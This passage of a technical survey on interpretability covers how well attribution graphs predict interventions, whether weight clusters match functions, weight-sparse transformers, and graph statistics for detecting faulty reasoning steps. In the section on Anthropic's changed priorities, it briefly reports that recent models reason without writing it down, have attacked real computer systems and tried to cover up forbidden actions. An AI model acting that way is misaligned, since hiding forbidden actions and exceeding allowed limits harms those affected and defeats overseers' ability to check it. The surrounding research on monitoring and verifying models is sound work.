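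One test ablated each feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the original model's output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation did. This supports using total influence to prune graphs.

In a second test, on pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graph and measured how much the activations of later features changed, relative to their original values. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72. Its square is 0.52, so influence accounts for about half of the variation in the ranking of effects. The influence score and the measured changes both ignore sign, so the correlation doesn't test whether the graph correctly distinguishes excitation from inhibition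 between features.

Some of the agreement is also automatic. Suppose feature A excites feature B, which excites feature C. When researchers inhibit A with the attention patterns frozen, they subtract the same decoder vectors that determine the edge from A to B, so B will almost certainly fall. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the effect on C as the real test. The correlation of 0.72 presumably includes many pairs like A and B, so it may overstate how well graphs predict effects over several steps.

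In the most demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbation to the original 18L model and to its local replacement model, then compared the resulting changes in activations at each later layer. One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity between the changes was about 0.8, and the squared error was about 0.4 of the squared size of the original model's change. A cosine of 0.8 alone implies a relative squared error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so nearly all the error at this layer is in the direction of the change rather than its size. For other layers and kinds of perturbation, the cosine ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8.

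The errors compounded further downstream. Predictions of the direction of changes got worse gradually, but predictions of their size could be badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalization causes this, because normalization in the original model rescales the residual stream when the activations change. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better but were also slightly worse at predicting the direction of changes, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more accurate account of the mechanism. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, so the cross-layer design isn't the main cause of the errors.

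The case studies used an easier test than this, which may be why inhibiting a group of features usually had the expected effect there. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole supernode at once and checked only whether other features and the output moved in the right direction. They also tried intervening at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. To change the output noticeably, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activations instead of setting them to zero. In the acronym example, inhibiting the supernode for saying a word with A in second place did little at a strength of −1 and had an effect only at −5.

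A short chain in an attribution graph is a reasonable hypothesis about the model's own computation, particularly when someone has inhibited the chain's first feature and seen the last one change. A long chain with no such test is much weaker evidence, because the replacement model's errors grow with every layer. The exact edge weights are less reliable than their signs and the graph's broad pattern.

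### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, the team that developed attribution graphs announced that explaining models completely was no longer its main focus. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's long-term agenda had been to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

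Part of the reason is urgency, because recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch by reading their output. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Lindsey also writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while methods that translate internal activity into text are making progress.

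Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress empirically.

Both decisions are judgements about where research effort is best spent, made by people with long experience of the methods, and not tests of whether graphs are accurate. They are a reason to doubt that extracted graphs will soon add up to a full description of a large model, but not much of a reason to avoid using a graph for a narrower purpose. For example, an investigator who asks which part of a prompt led a model to break a rule doesn't need a complete or unique graph. The graph only needs to suggest one cause, as long as changing that cause in the original model also changes what the model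 does.

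## Whether clusters in the graph correspond to functions

Someone who needs a graph only for a narrow purpose still has to know which part to look at. This would be easier if the graph divided into modules that one can study separately. The word "module" has two meanings. A structural module is a group of units with strong edges between them and weak edges to the rest of the network. A functional module is a group of units that does one identifiable job, such as recognising wheels. One can find structural modules from the weights alone, but finding functional ones requires running the network.

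If clusters in the weight graph corresponded to functions, the graph would show how a network divides up its work without anyone running it on an input. Supernodes in attribution graphs can't settle whether they do, because researchers group features into supernodes partly by their apparent function.

### Normalized cuts and spectral clustering

Filan and colleagues looked for structural modules in the weight graphs of image classifiers and scored each division of a graph by its normalized cut. The degree of a neuron is the sum of its edge weights, and the volume of a cluster X, vol(X), is the sum of its neurons' degrees. If W(X, X̄) is the total weight of the edges between X and the rest of the graph, then

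n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

Each term of the n-cut is the fraction of the edge weight at a cluster's neurons that connects them to neurons outside the cluster. With k clusters, the n-cut is therefore between 0 and k, and a lower value means the clusters are better separated.

For example, suppose four neurons form a chain with edge weights a–b = 4, b–c = 1 and c–d = 4. Their degrees are 4, 5, 5 and 4.

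| Clusters | Calculation | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} and {c, d} | 1/9 + 1/9 | 2/9 ≈ 0.22 |
| {a} and {b, c, d} | 4/4 + 4/14 | 1.29 |
| {a, c} and {b, d} | 9/9 + 9/9 | 2 |

Dividing by volume keeps the score from favouring tiny clusters. Suppose a fifth neuron e joins the chain, connected to d by an edge of weight 0.5. Splitting off e cuts an edge weight of 0.5, while splitting the chain between b and c cuts 1. But splitting off e cuts all of e's edge weight, so the n-cut is 0.5/0.5 + 0.5/18.5 = 1.03, compared with 1/9 + 1/10 = 0.21 for the split between b and c.

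Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem, in which each neuron gets coordinates instead of a cluster label. It uses the matrix

L = I − D⁻¹A

where A contains the edge weights and D has the degrees on its diagonal. If we give each neuron a number, L returns the difference between that number and the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers that L merely multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is low, each neuron's number is close to its neighbours' average, so strongly connected neurons have similar numbers.

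The algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues, uses each neuron's k numbers in them as its coordinates, and groups nearby neurons with k-means. In the chain of four, the first eigenvector gives every neuron the same number, and the second is (1, 0.8, −0.8, −1), with an eigenvalue of 0.2. For neuron b, the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers is (4 × 1 + 1 × −0.8) / 5 = 0.64, and 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, which equals 0.2 × 0.8. Neurons a and b end up close together and far from c and d, so k-means finds the best division. In larger graphs the algorithm may miss the best division, so the lowest possible n-cut may be lower than the published one.

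### Clusters in trained image classifiers

In 2021, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They divided each network into 12 clusters, then clustered 50 copies of it whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

The comparison with shuffled copies is necessary because any uneven set of weights forms some clusters by chance, especially when most of the weights are zero. A shuffled copy has the same weights in each layer but not their learned arrangement. These are averages over five networks of each kind, where "pruned" means that training continued while 90% of the weights were removed:

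| Network | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 photographs, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 photographs, dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

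Pruning lowered the n-cut of the first MLPs by 1.14, but it also lowered their shuffled copies' n-cut by 0.98, so most of the change came from having fewer edges. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a clearer effect, tripling the gap between pruned MLPs and their shuffled copies.

Even the most clusterable MLPs in the table are far from having separate parts. An n-cut of 8.35 over 12 clusters means that, on average, 70% of the edge weight at a cluster's neurons leads out of the cluster, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies.

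The results for convolutional networks mostly went against the idea that training produces clusters. None of the 40 small convolutional networks that Filan and colleagues pruned was more clustered than all of its shuffled versions. VGG is a larger design with 13 convolutional layers, and only 10 of the 50 VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 met that standard. Nine of those ten were pruned networks trained with dropout.

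An n-cut can also be low merely because a few small groups of neurons have almost no connection to the rest. This apparently happened in some MLPs trained with a penalty on the squares of the weights, which had n-cuts near zero. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero. That keeps meaningless clusters out of the averages, but it also means the results for this penalty describe a selected set of networks. Nearly disconnected groups might also explain why some shuffled VGGs had such low n-cuts.

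In a further test, nearly all of the pruned MLPs beat all 320 of their shuffles with 4, 7 or 10 clusters, but none did with two clusters.

Filan and colleagues got more consistent results from six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Each network was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, but the differences were small, with n-cuts 1% to 7% below the shuffled average. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut, at 2.91, but its shuffled copies averaged 2.94. Its low score therefore comes almost entirely from its architecture, which sends information through parallel branches.

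### Whether clusters do separate jobs

A low n-cut doesn't show that the clusters do different things. To find out where clusters come from, Filan and colleagues designed tasks that a network could split up. In one, each image showed two digits side by side and the answer was the last digit of their sum, so it would help to process the two halves separately. After pruning, the MLPs trained on this task had an n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their shuffled copies. When both halves showed the same digit and the answer was that digit, the gap was much smaller (8.92 against 9.04).

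Another experiment is evidence against equating clusters with functions. Ten MLPs memorised 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. All ten were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, with an average n-cut of 8.75 compared with 9.15 for the copies, about the same gap as for real digits. MLPs trained on 60,000 random images, too many for them to memorise, were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Clusters therefore seem to form when a network learns something, even if the task, like memorising random labels, has no subtasks that a person would recognise.

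Hod and colleagues tested the clusters' functions directly. They divided each cluster by layer and compared each resulting group of neurons with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group counted as important if removing it reduced accuracy more than removing the random groups did. They also tested whether each group was coherent, meaning that its neurons respond to related things. In one test, they removed the group and checked whether accuracy fell much more on some image classes than on others. In another, they generated an image to activate the whole group as strongly as possible and measured the group's response.

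Unusually many groups were important, but the typical group often wasn't. In VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, removing a group of neurons found from the weights did roughly 50% more damage than removing a random group. In the CIFAR-10 VGGs, it did only about half as much damage as removing a random group, even though unusually many groups ranked as highly important. The random groups weren't matched for the size of their neurons' weights, so some of the groups found from the weights may be important only because they contain strongly connected neurons.

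The groups didn't specialise in classes. In all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, removing a group spread the damage more evenly over the classes, on average, than removing a random group did. In the two large VGGs, however, groups found from the weights responded to the generated images about 10% to 20% more strongly than random groups, which suggests that their neurons detect related visual features. When Hod and colleagues used correlations as edges in the CIFAR-10 VGGs, the groups responded about twice as strongly as random ones. That is less surprising, since neurons whose activations rise together should be easier to activate with one image.

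These tests support using clusters to choose which neurons to study first. Hod and colleagues describe their method as a way to screen for interesting groups, and it doesn't identify what a group does.

### What pruning reveals

Nobody knows the correct way to split an image classifier's task into subtasks, so Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, trained MLPs on logical functions with a known structure. In one function, outputs y₁ and y₂ depend only on inputs x₁ and x₂, while y₃ and y₄ depend only on x₃ and x₄. A network that computes this function could consist of two unconnected halves.

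The connection between an input and an output was measured by multiplying the absolute weights along each path and adding up the products. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change this measure. In networks with one hidden layer, connections within each half were significantly stronger than those between the halves. In networks with two or three hidden layers, the difference was not significant, although every network computed the function perfectly.

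One possible reason is that absolute weights hide cancellation. Suppose x₁ reaches y₃ through two hidden neurons, along paths with weight products of 3 and −3. When both neurons are active, the effects cancel, so y₃ doesn't depend on x₁, but the measure gives a connection of 6. A weight graph can therefore look tangled even if the function the network computes has separate parts.

A second function had an intermediate result that many outputs reuse. A network with hidden layers of three and two neurons could learn it, but wider networks spread the work over nearly all of their neurons. Patil and colleagues therefore pruned the networks in two stages:

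1. Remove the neurons that affect the loss least, retrain, and repeat until accuracy can no longer recover.
2. Do the same with the edges that have the smallest weights.

Removing neurons first forces the network to reuse the remaining ones. Removing only edges usually reduced the second hidden layer to the two neurons it needed but failed to reduce the first layer to three.

After both stages, the method groups neurons that lead to the same later neurons and merges strongly connected groups in neighbouring layers. This usually recovered the known modules if the network had enough layers. When a network had to name each of two digits shown side by side, the pruned network consisted of two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials.

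The method did less well with functions whose parts share many inputs. On a harder task, where a network had to combine two digits with logical operations, the method rarely assigned the middle layers correctly. The modules also depended on the network's depth. For one function with five levels, networks with enough layers showed separate modules for the intermediate result and the outputs, while shallower networks merged them.

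These experiments show that structural and functional modules can coincide when a task has separable parts and the network is pruned as far as possible. But each round of pruning includes retraining, so the modules in the final network are better evidence of how the task divides than of how the original network worked.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found that the benefit doesn't carry over to the vision transformer DeiT-III. Zhang measured modularity as the average n-cut of shuffled copies minus the n-cut of the network, so a larger gap means more modular weights. The gap rose from 0.27 in the original model to 0.54 after removing 70% of the weights and 1.03 after removing 90%. Part of the increase came from which weights were removed, since the gap at 70% fell to 0.33 when Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights among their existing positions.

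Zhang then extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator". Each circuit had to reproduce the model's own decisions about the class under mean ablation. In the original model, a class circuit contained 15% of the 74,160 vertices, or about 11,000. After pruning and retraining, the circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger, and the vertices shared by nearly all of them made up at least as large a part of the circuits as before.

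To check whether the circuits were too inaccurate to show a difference, Zhang pruned the model without retraining it and then restored some of the removed weights. Restoring weights inside a class's own circuit undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere. The circuits therefore contain what each class depends on, and the weights became more modular without making the decisions any simpler. Zhang also cites earlier research on toy networks with built-in modules, in which the modules specialised only when they were almost completely separate.

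### Training networks to form clusters

If ordinary training leaves most edge weight between clusters, researchers can train a network to keep more of it inside them. In a simple version of this, Filan and colleagues randomly assigned neurons to ten groups before training and weakened the edges between groups. After training and pruning, digit-recognising MLPs had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 without this step, and were no less accurate. The same method didn't make convolutional networks more clusterable after pruning.

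Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, applied pressure throughout training. Their measure of clusterability is the share of the squared weights in a layer that lies inside clusters:

C = Σ w² (inside clusters) / Σ w² (all)

If a layer has weights of 3 and 3 inside clusters and 1 and 1 between them, C is (9 + 9)/(9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 0.9. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the best division into two clusters that the researchers found scored only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. They then arbitrarily assigned neurons to four equal clusters and trained networks both to do their task and to raise C. A small transformer trained this way learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) perfectly with completely separate clusters.

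Modularity made circuits smaller in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Golechha and colleagues removed every edge that wasn't needed to recognise a given class, and the remaining circuits had on average 61% more parameters in an ordinary network than in the modular one. The deleted connections between clusters can't explain this difference, because they made up only 0.4% of the network's parameters.

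However, the clusters did not become more specialised. Some clusters in the modular CIFAR-10 network were both necessary and sufficient for a class, such as trucks, but the ordinary network had similarly specialised clusters.

Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned three language models. In GPT-2, modular training made the clusters less interchangeable. In the ordinary version, three or four clusters could each predict many of the tokens alone, while in the modular version usually only one or two could. But most tokens in the modular GPT-2 needed more than one cluster, and with only one cluster of layer 5 switched on, the model got 80% of its predictions wrong. In Pythia, the modular version behaved much like the ordinary one. In a small Gemma model trained on chemistry questions, no cluster specialised in a category of question, and the modular version performed worse. The researchers suggest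 that a network may divide its work in ways that don't match the categories they tested.

### Networks with very few weights

Another way to get a readable graph is to train the model with most of its edges removed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes small language models that OpenAI trained on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

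One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 vertices and 9 edges, where each vertex is one neuron or one entry of a vector in the model. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One signals the presence of a quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head much later in the model uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

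A circuit of 7 vertices and 4 edges determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If each bracket contributes 1, two open brackets give an average of 0.1 after 20 tokens but only 0.02 after 100. This dilution implies that the model will close long nested lists incorrectly. The complete model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

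Even here, the functional modules aren't isolated clusters. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The researchers found this circuit by pruning the model for a task. They are optimistic that someone could trace it without data from the task, but not that someone could do the same for the bracket circuit. The bracket circuit's components have 283 edges, and the parts left out of its description have another 1,217.

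At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes its predictions worse. The paper estimates that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary one of similar ability, for both training and use. This is partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Making the models larger improved the trade-off between capability and readability, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

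Sparse models might still help to explain ordinary ones. In experiments they call preliminary, the researchers trained a sparse model together with an ordinary one and learned "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to carry the change over to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to output a single mark instead of a double one.

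*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) largely reproduced the smaller circuits but found that the search could produce misleading ones. In one test, the circuit had to output "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one opening with a woman's name. The task is nonsense, so there is no reason to expect the model to contain a mechanism for it. The search still found a circuit of about 30 vertices that did the task with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 vertices.

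Drori also studied sentences such as "When Mia was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her" because it refers to the first person. In the sentences used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the opposite-gender rule. But many of the 77 successful searches returned circuits that nearly always failed on same-gender sentences, and some vertices had different roles in the circuit and in the full model.

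Drori attributes the problem to the search, not to sparse training. Drori's circuits were also easier to fake than OpenAI's, because ablating vertices to zero gave smaller circuits than the original paper's mean ablation. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted what the complete model would do on new inputs, a test that Drori's circuits failed.

One can avoid the search altogether by studying individual edges. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one nonzero MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a verb of speaking". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost performance came back:

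recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored by the rule − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only on tokens where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, the recovery is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. A rule passed if its recovery was at least 0.75, restoring the weight on all other tokens recovered at most 0.25, and the rule applied to at most half of all tokens.

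On new text, rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories. The figure was 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same architecture as the story model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another small ordinary model. Weight sparsity therefore makes individual edges much easier to interpret, but at least 85% of the edges in these sparse models have no short description that passes the test.

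## Whether the shape of a graph predicts behaviour

Most edges have no short description, but we can still measure the graph as a whole. A program can compute statistics such as the number of edges or the typical path length for thousands of graphs, without anyone knowing what the vertices mean. These statistics would be valuable if they predicted something about a model's behaviour, such as whether a step in its reasoning is wrong.

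### Statistics of a whole graph

Take five vertices joined by five weighted edges, ignoring direction:

a–b = 0.9, b–c = 0.8, a–c = 0.6, c–d = 0.5, d–e = 0.3

Here, the degree of a vertex is its number of edges, so c has degree 3 and e has degree 1. A hub is a vertex with a much higher degree than most.

Density is the number of edges divided by the number that could exist. An undirected graph with five vertices can have up to 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 edges, so if it has five, its density is 5/10 = 0.5. In a directed graph, the usual formula allows two edges per pair of vertices, one each way. An attribution graph has no cycles, so each pair can have only one of the two edges and the density can't exceed 0.5.

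Path length is the number of edges on the shortest route between two vertices. The path lengths for the ten pairs add up to 17, for an average of 1.7.

The clustering coefficient measures how often a vertex's neighbours are also joined to each other. In the notation of *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* (2025),

C = (1/n) Σ 2Tᵢ / [kᵢ(kᵢ − 1)]

where n is the number of vertices, kᵢ is the degree of vertex i, and Tᵢ is the number of triangles it belongs to. Vertices a and b score 1 because each has two neighbours that share an edge. Only one of the three pairs of c's neighbours shares an edge, so c scores 1/3. Vertex d scores 0, and so by convention does e, which has only one neighbour. The average is 0.47.

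These statistics ignore the weights, so they depend on how strong an edge must be to count. Persistent homology avoids choosing a threshold. It starts with no edges, adds them from strongest to weakest, and records the weight at which each edge joins separate parts of the graph or closes a cycle. In the example, the edge of 0.9 joins a to b, and the edge of 0.8 joins c to both. The edge of 0.6 closes a cycle, since a and c are already connected. The last two edges, of 0.5 and 0.3, bring in d and e. The four joining edges form the maximum spanning tree, the heaviest set of edges that connects every vertex without a cycle.

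All of these numbers partly reflect the size of the graph and the way researchers drew it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits had an average density of 0.150 in Pythia-70m and 0.036 in the much larger Pythia-1.4b. Model choice explained 93% of the variation in density, while the group of inputs used to find the circuit had no significant effect. Some of this variation arises because density falls as a graph gains vertices if its average degree stays the same. A graph with ten vertices and ten edges has the same average degree as the example but a density of only 0.22.

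Whether a feature looks like a hub also depends on the method. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) traced 4,065 features in one layer of a model trained on gene activity in individual cells. The features had 343 edges on average, but 72 had over 1,000. An earlier trace of just 30 selected features had given an average of 1,737, using more cells and following the features through 12 later layers instead of 3. The paper suggests that the hubs are bottlenecks for information, but a large number of edges alone can't establish that.

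A structural statistic is therefore convincing as a predictor only if it passes four tests:

- It predicts better than simple measurements that need no graph, such as the model's confidence or the variance of its weights.
- It still works at a different granularity, for example with tokens as vertices instead of features.
- It works on tasks that played no part in fitting it.
- When researchers change the structure in question, the behaviour changes as predicted.

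### Neural persistence and the variance of weights

*Neural Persistence* (2018) proposed a measure of a network's structural complexity that nearly passed for a success until someone tried the first test. It treats each layer as a separate weight graph, with the layer's inputs on one side and its outputs on the other. It takes absolute weights, divides them by the largest in the network, and finds the maximum spanning tree. With the usual exponent of 2, the score is

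NP = √(1 + Σ(1 − w)²)

where the sum runs over the weights w in the tree. Researchers then scale the score to lie between 0 and 1 and average it over the layers.

NP can depend on how the weights are arranged. Suppose a layer has three inputs, three outputs, four weights of 1 and five of 0.1. If the large weights connect two inputs to two outputs, one of them closes a cycle, so the tree contains three weights of 1 and two of 0.1. Before scaling, NP is √(1 + 2 × 0.81) = 1.62. If the large weights form a chain instead, all four are in the tree and NP is √(1 + 0.81) = 1.35.

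Neural persistence was proposed as a way to decide when to stop training. Researchers normally set aside some data and stop when performance on it no longer improves. They could instead stop when the neural persistence score no longer grows, and use all the data for training.

Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, tested whether trained networks have any arrangement of weights that the score can detect. They trained image classifiers and, as in the n-cut tests, shuffled the weights within each layer, which leaves the variance unchanged. Shuffling changed the score a lot in single-layer classifiers. In deeper networks, it usually changed the first layer's score, but the scores of later layers mostly changed by less than 0.02, about as much as they vary between training runs.

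Neural persistence detected no arrangement in the later layers, so it mainly tracked the variance of their weights. When Girrbach and colleagues used the variance instead to decide when to stop training, training lasted two epochs (passes through the data) longer on average, and test accuracy was slightly higher. The variance also distinguished networks trained in different ways about as well, and it takes far less computation. The later layers may still have structure that neural persistence doesn't detect, since shuffling slightly raised the n-cut of similar networks.

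Girrbach and colleagues then proposed a replacement, deep graph persistence, which covers the whole network. It standardizes the weights in each layer to reduce the effect of variance, then scores each input-output pair by the strongest path between them, where a path's strength is that of its weakest edge. For example, if one path has weights of 0.9 and 0.2 and another has 0.5 and 0.6, the pair's score is 0.5. Deep graph persistence was no better for deciding when to stop training.

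A version that multiplies each weight by the activation it receives did better at a different task, detecting corrupted batches of images. For batches of 100 photographs with randomly blackened pixels, it detected the corruption 80% of the time, compared with 59% for the corresponding version of neural persistence and 37% for the classifier's output probabilities. It was less successful with blur, and it didn't match the other methods on rotated or enlarged images. Standardizing the weights accounted for much of the gain. On noisy images of digits, that step alone raised the older method's detection rate from 37% to 75%, and the new graph added only four more points.

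### Correlation graphs of small networks

Persistent homology can also be computed from activations. In neuroscience, a functional connectome is a graph of which brain regions are active together. In *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2024) built the equivalent for small image classifiers, with hidden neurons as vertices and edges weighted by the absolute correlation between two neurons' activations. They recorded the edge weights at which components joined and cycles closed.

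They trained 80 networks on each of three image datasets: 20 with batch normalization, 20 with dropout, 20 with a penalty on squared weights, and 20 with none of these. They then sorted each set of 80 graphs into four groups without using the training labels. Purity, the share of graphs whose training setup was the most common in their group, was 0.78 for digits, 0.87 for clothing and 0.88 for photographs. When they compared the graphs edge by edge instead, purity was 0.32, 0.34 and 0.51.

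That baseline had little chance of working because the order of neurons is arbitrary. The tenth neuron in one network has nothing to do with the tenth in another. A fairer baseline would be a single sorted list of all the correlations, which ignores both order and topology. The digit networks have 192 hidden neurons and therefore 18,336 edges, of which 191 join components and 18,145 close cycles. The two lists divide these edges' weights between them, so the single list would contain the same numbers without the topology. Songdechakraiwut and Wu don't report results for this baseline. As with neural persistence, the success may come mostly from the spread of the weights.

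They also made a separate graph for each class of image, such as all the sevens, and sorted 200 graphs into ten groups. Purity, the share of graphs that belong to the most common class in their group, was between 0.46 and 0.57. They compare this with 0.1 for random grouping, but random groups of 20 would score about 0.2, because the most common class in each group would usually have more than two graphs. The result is still well above chance, and it suggests that networks process different classes with different patterns of correlation.

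### Detecting wrong reasoning steps

Using a network's internal graph to tell correct from incorrect reasoning would be much more useful than using it to tell sevens from ones, which has little practical use because the image already shows the digit. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried this with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using a method called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV).

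The model solved problems in written steps. Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder for each MLP layer, with 131,072 features of which 128 are active at a time. For every step, they drew an attribution graph at the step's last token, pruned it to the vertices and edges that account for about 80% of the influence, and summarized it in three families of statistics:

- global statistics, which are the number of active features and vertices, the probability of the likeliest next token, and the entropy (spread) of the output probabilities
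- vertex statistics, such as the average and maximum activation, the influence of the error nodes, and the number of active features in each layer
- topological statistics, including density, degree, the number of disconnected parts, and the shortest path from the prompt to the output

A classifier made of many small decision trees then learned to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong.

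The problems were Boolean expressions, such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. For the first two, Zhao and colleagues kept a step only if a larger language model and a program agreed on whether it was correct. For the word problems, they relied on the larger model. They discarded all steps after the first mistake, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation that uses an earlier wrong number counts as correct. Errors made up 0.2% of Boolean steps, 1.2% of arithmetic steps and 6.6% of word-problem steps.

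The table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 is guessing. The baselines were measures of the model's confidence and several methods that use its activations.

| Tested on | Best baseline | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on word problems | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
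| Word problems | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

When training and test problems were of the same kind, the graph classifier beat every baseline. It kept its advantage in arithmetic with 5, 7 and 10 operators, so it wasn't just recognising long problems. But it usually failed on a new kind of problem. In six tests of transfer from one task to another, it beat the best baseline only when going from arithmetic to Boolean problems, and it did worse than guessing in two. Training on all three tasks largely fixed these failures, but the classifier was then no longer being tested on a new kind of problem.

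Even an AUROC of 0.92 leaves many false alarms when errors are rare. When the classifier is set to catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it also flags 37% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps with 120 errors, it would catch 114 and raise about 3,700 false alarms. The best baseline would raise about 6,300.

The shape of the graph contributed little to these scores. Removing the topological statistics lowered the AUROC on arithmetic only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the global statistics lowered it to 0.896 and removing the vertex statistics lowered it to 0.883. Removing one family at a time can understate its value if the others contain the same information, but the classifier still beat the baselines without density or path length. Its inputs also included the output probability, the entropy and dozens of other numbers, while most baselines were a single score with no training.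 Comparing it with a classifier trained on the confidence measures alone would have been a better test of what the graph adds.

At the last token of an incorrect step, the model has already written the mistake, so the graph might reflect a reaction to the error instead of its cause. Zhao and colleagues therefore also drew graphs at the end of the previous step. These gave an AUROC of 0.86 for arithmetic, 0.69 for Boolean expressions and 0.70 for word problems, still above the best baselines, so at least part of the signal precedes the mistake.

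Zhao and colleagues corrected two errors, each by changing one feature. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then wrongly multiplied 7 by 14. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 first and reached the right answer, 147. In the other case, strengthening a multiplication feature corrected a mistake with a minus sign. These examples show that the graph can help locate a feature worth changing, but not that the graph's shape causes errors, since both interventions targeted a single feature because of its meaning. Two successes are also too few to show how often the approach would work.

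Drawing a graph for every step also takes far more computation than running the baselines. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific tool, not a practical way to check a model's reasoning.

### Attribution graphs of other failures

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied another kind of mistake, which models make when answering questions with the help of retrieved documents. They drew attribution graphs for Llama 3 8B but merged the features at each token, so each edge describes how much one token contributes to another. For each of three sets of questions that require combining several passages, they compared 500 correct answers with 500 incorrect ones.

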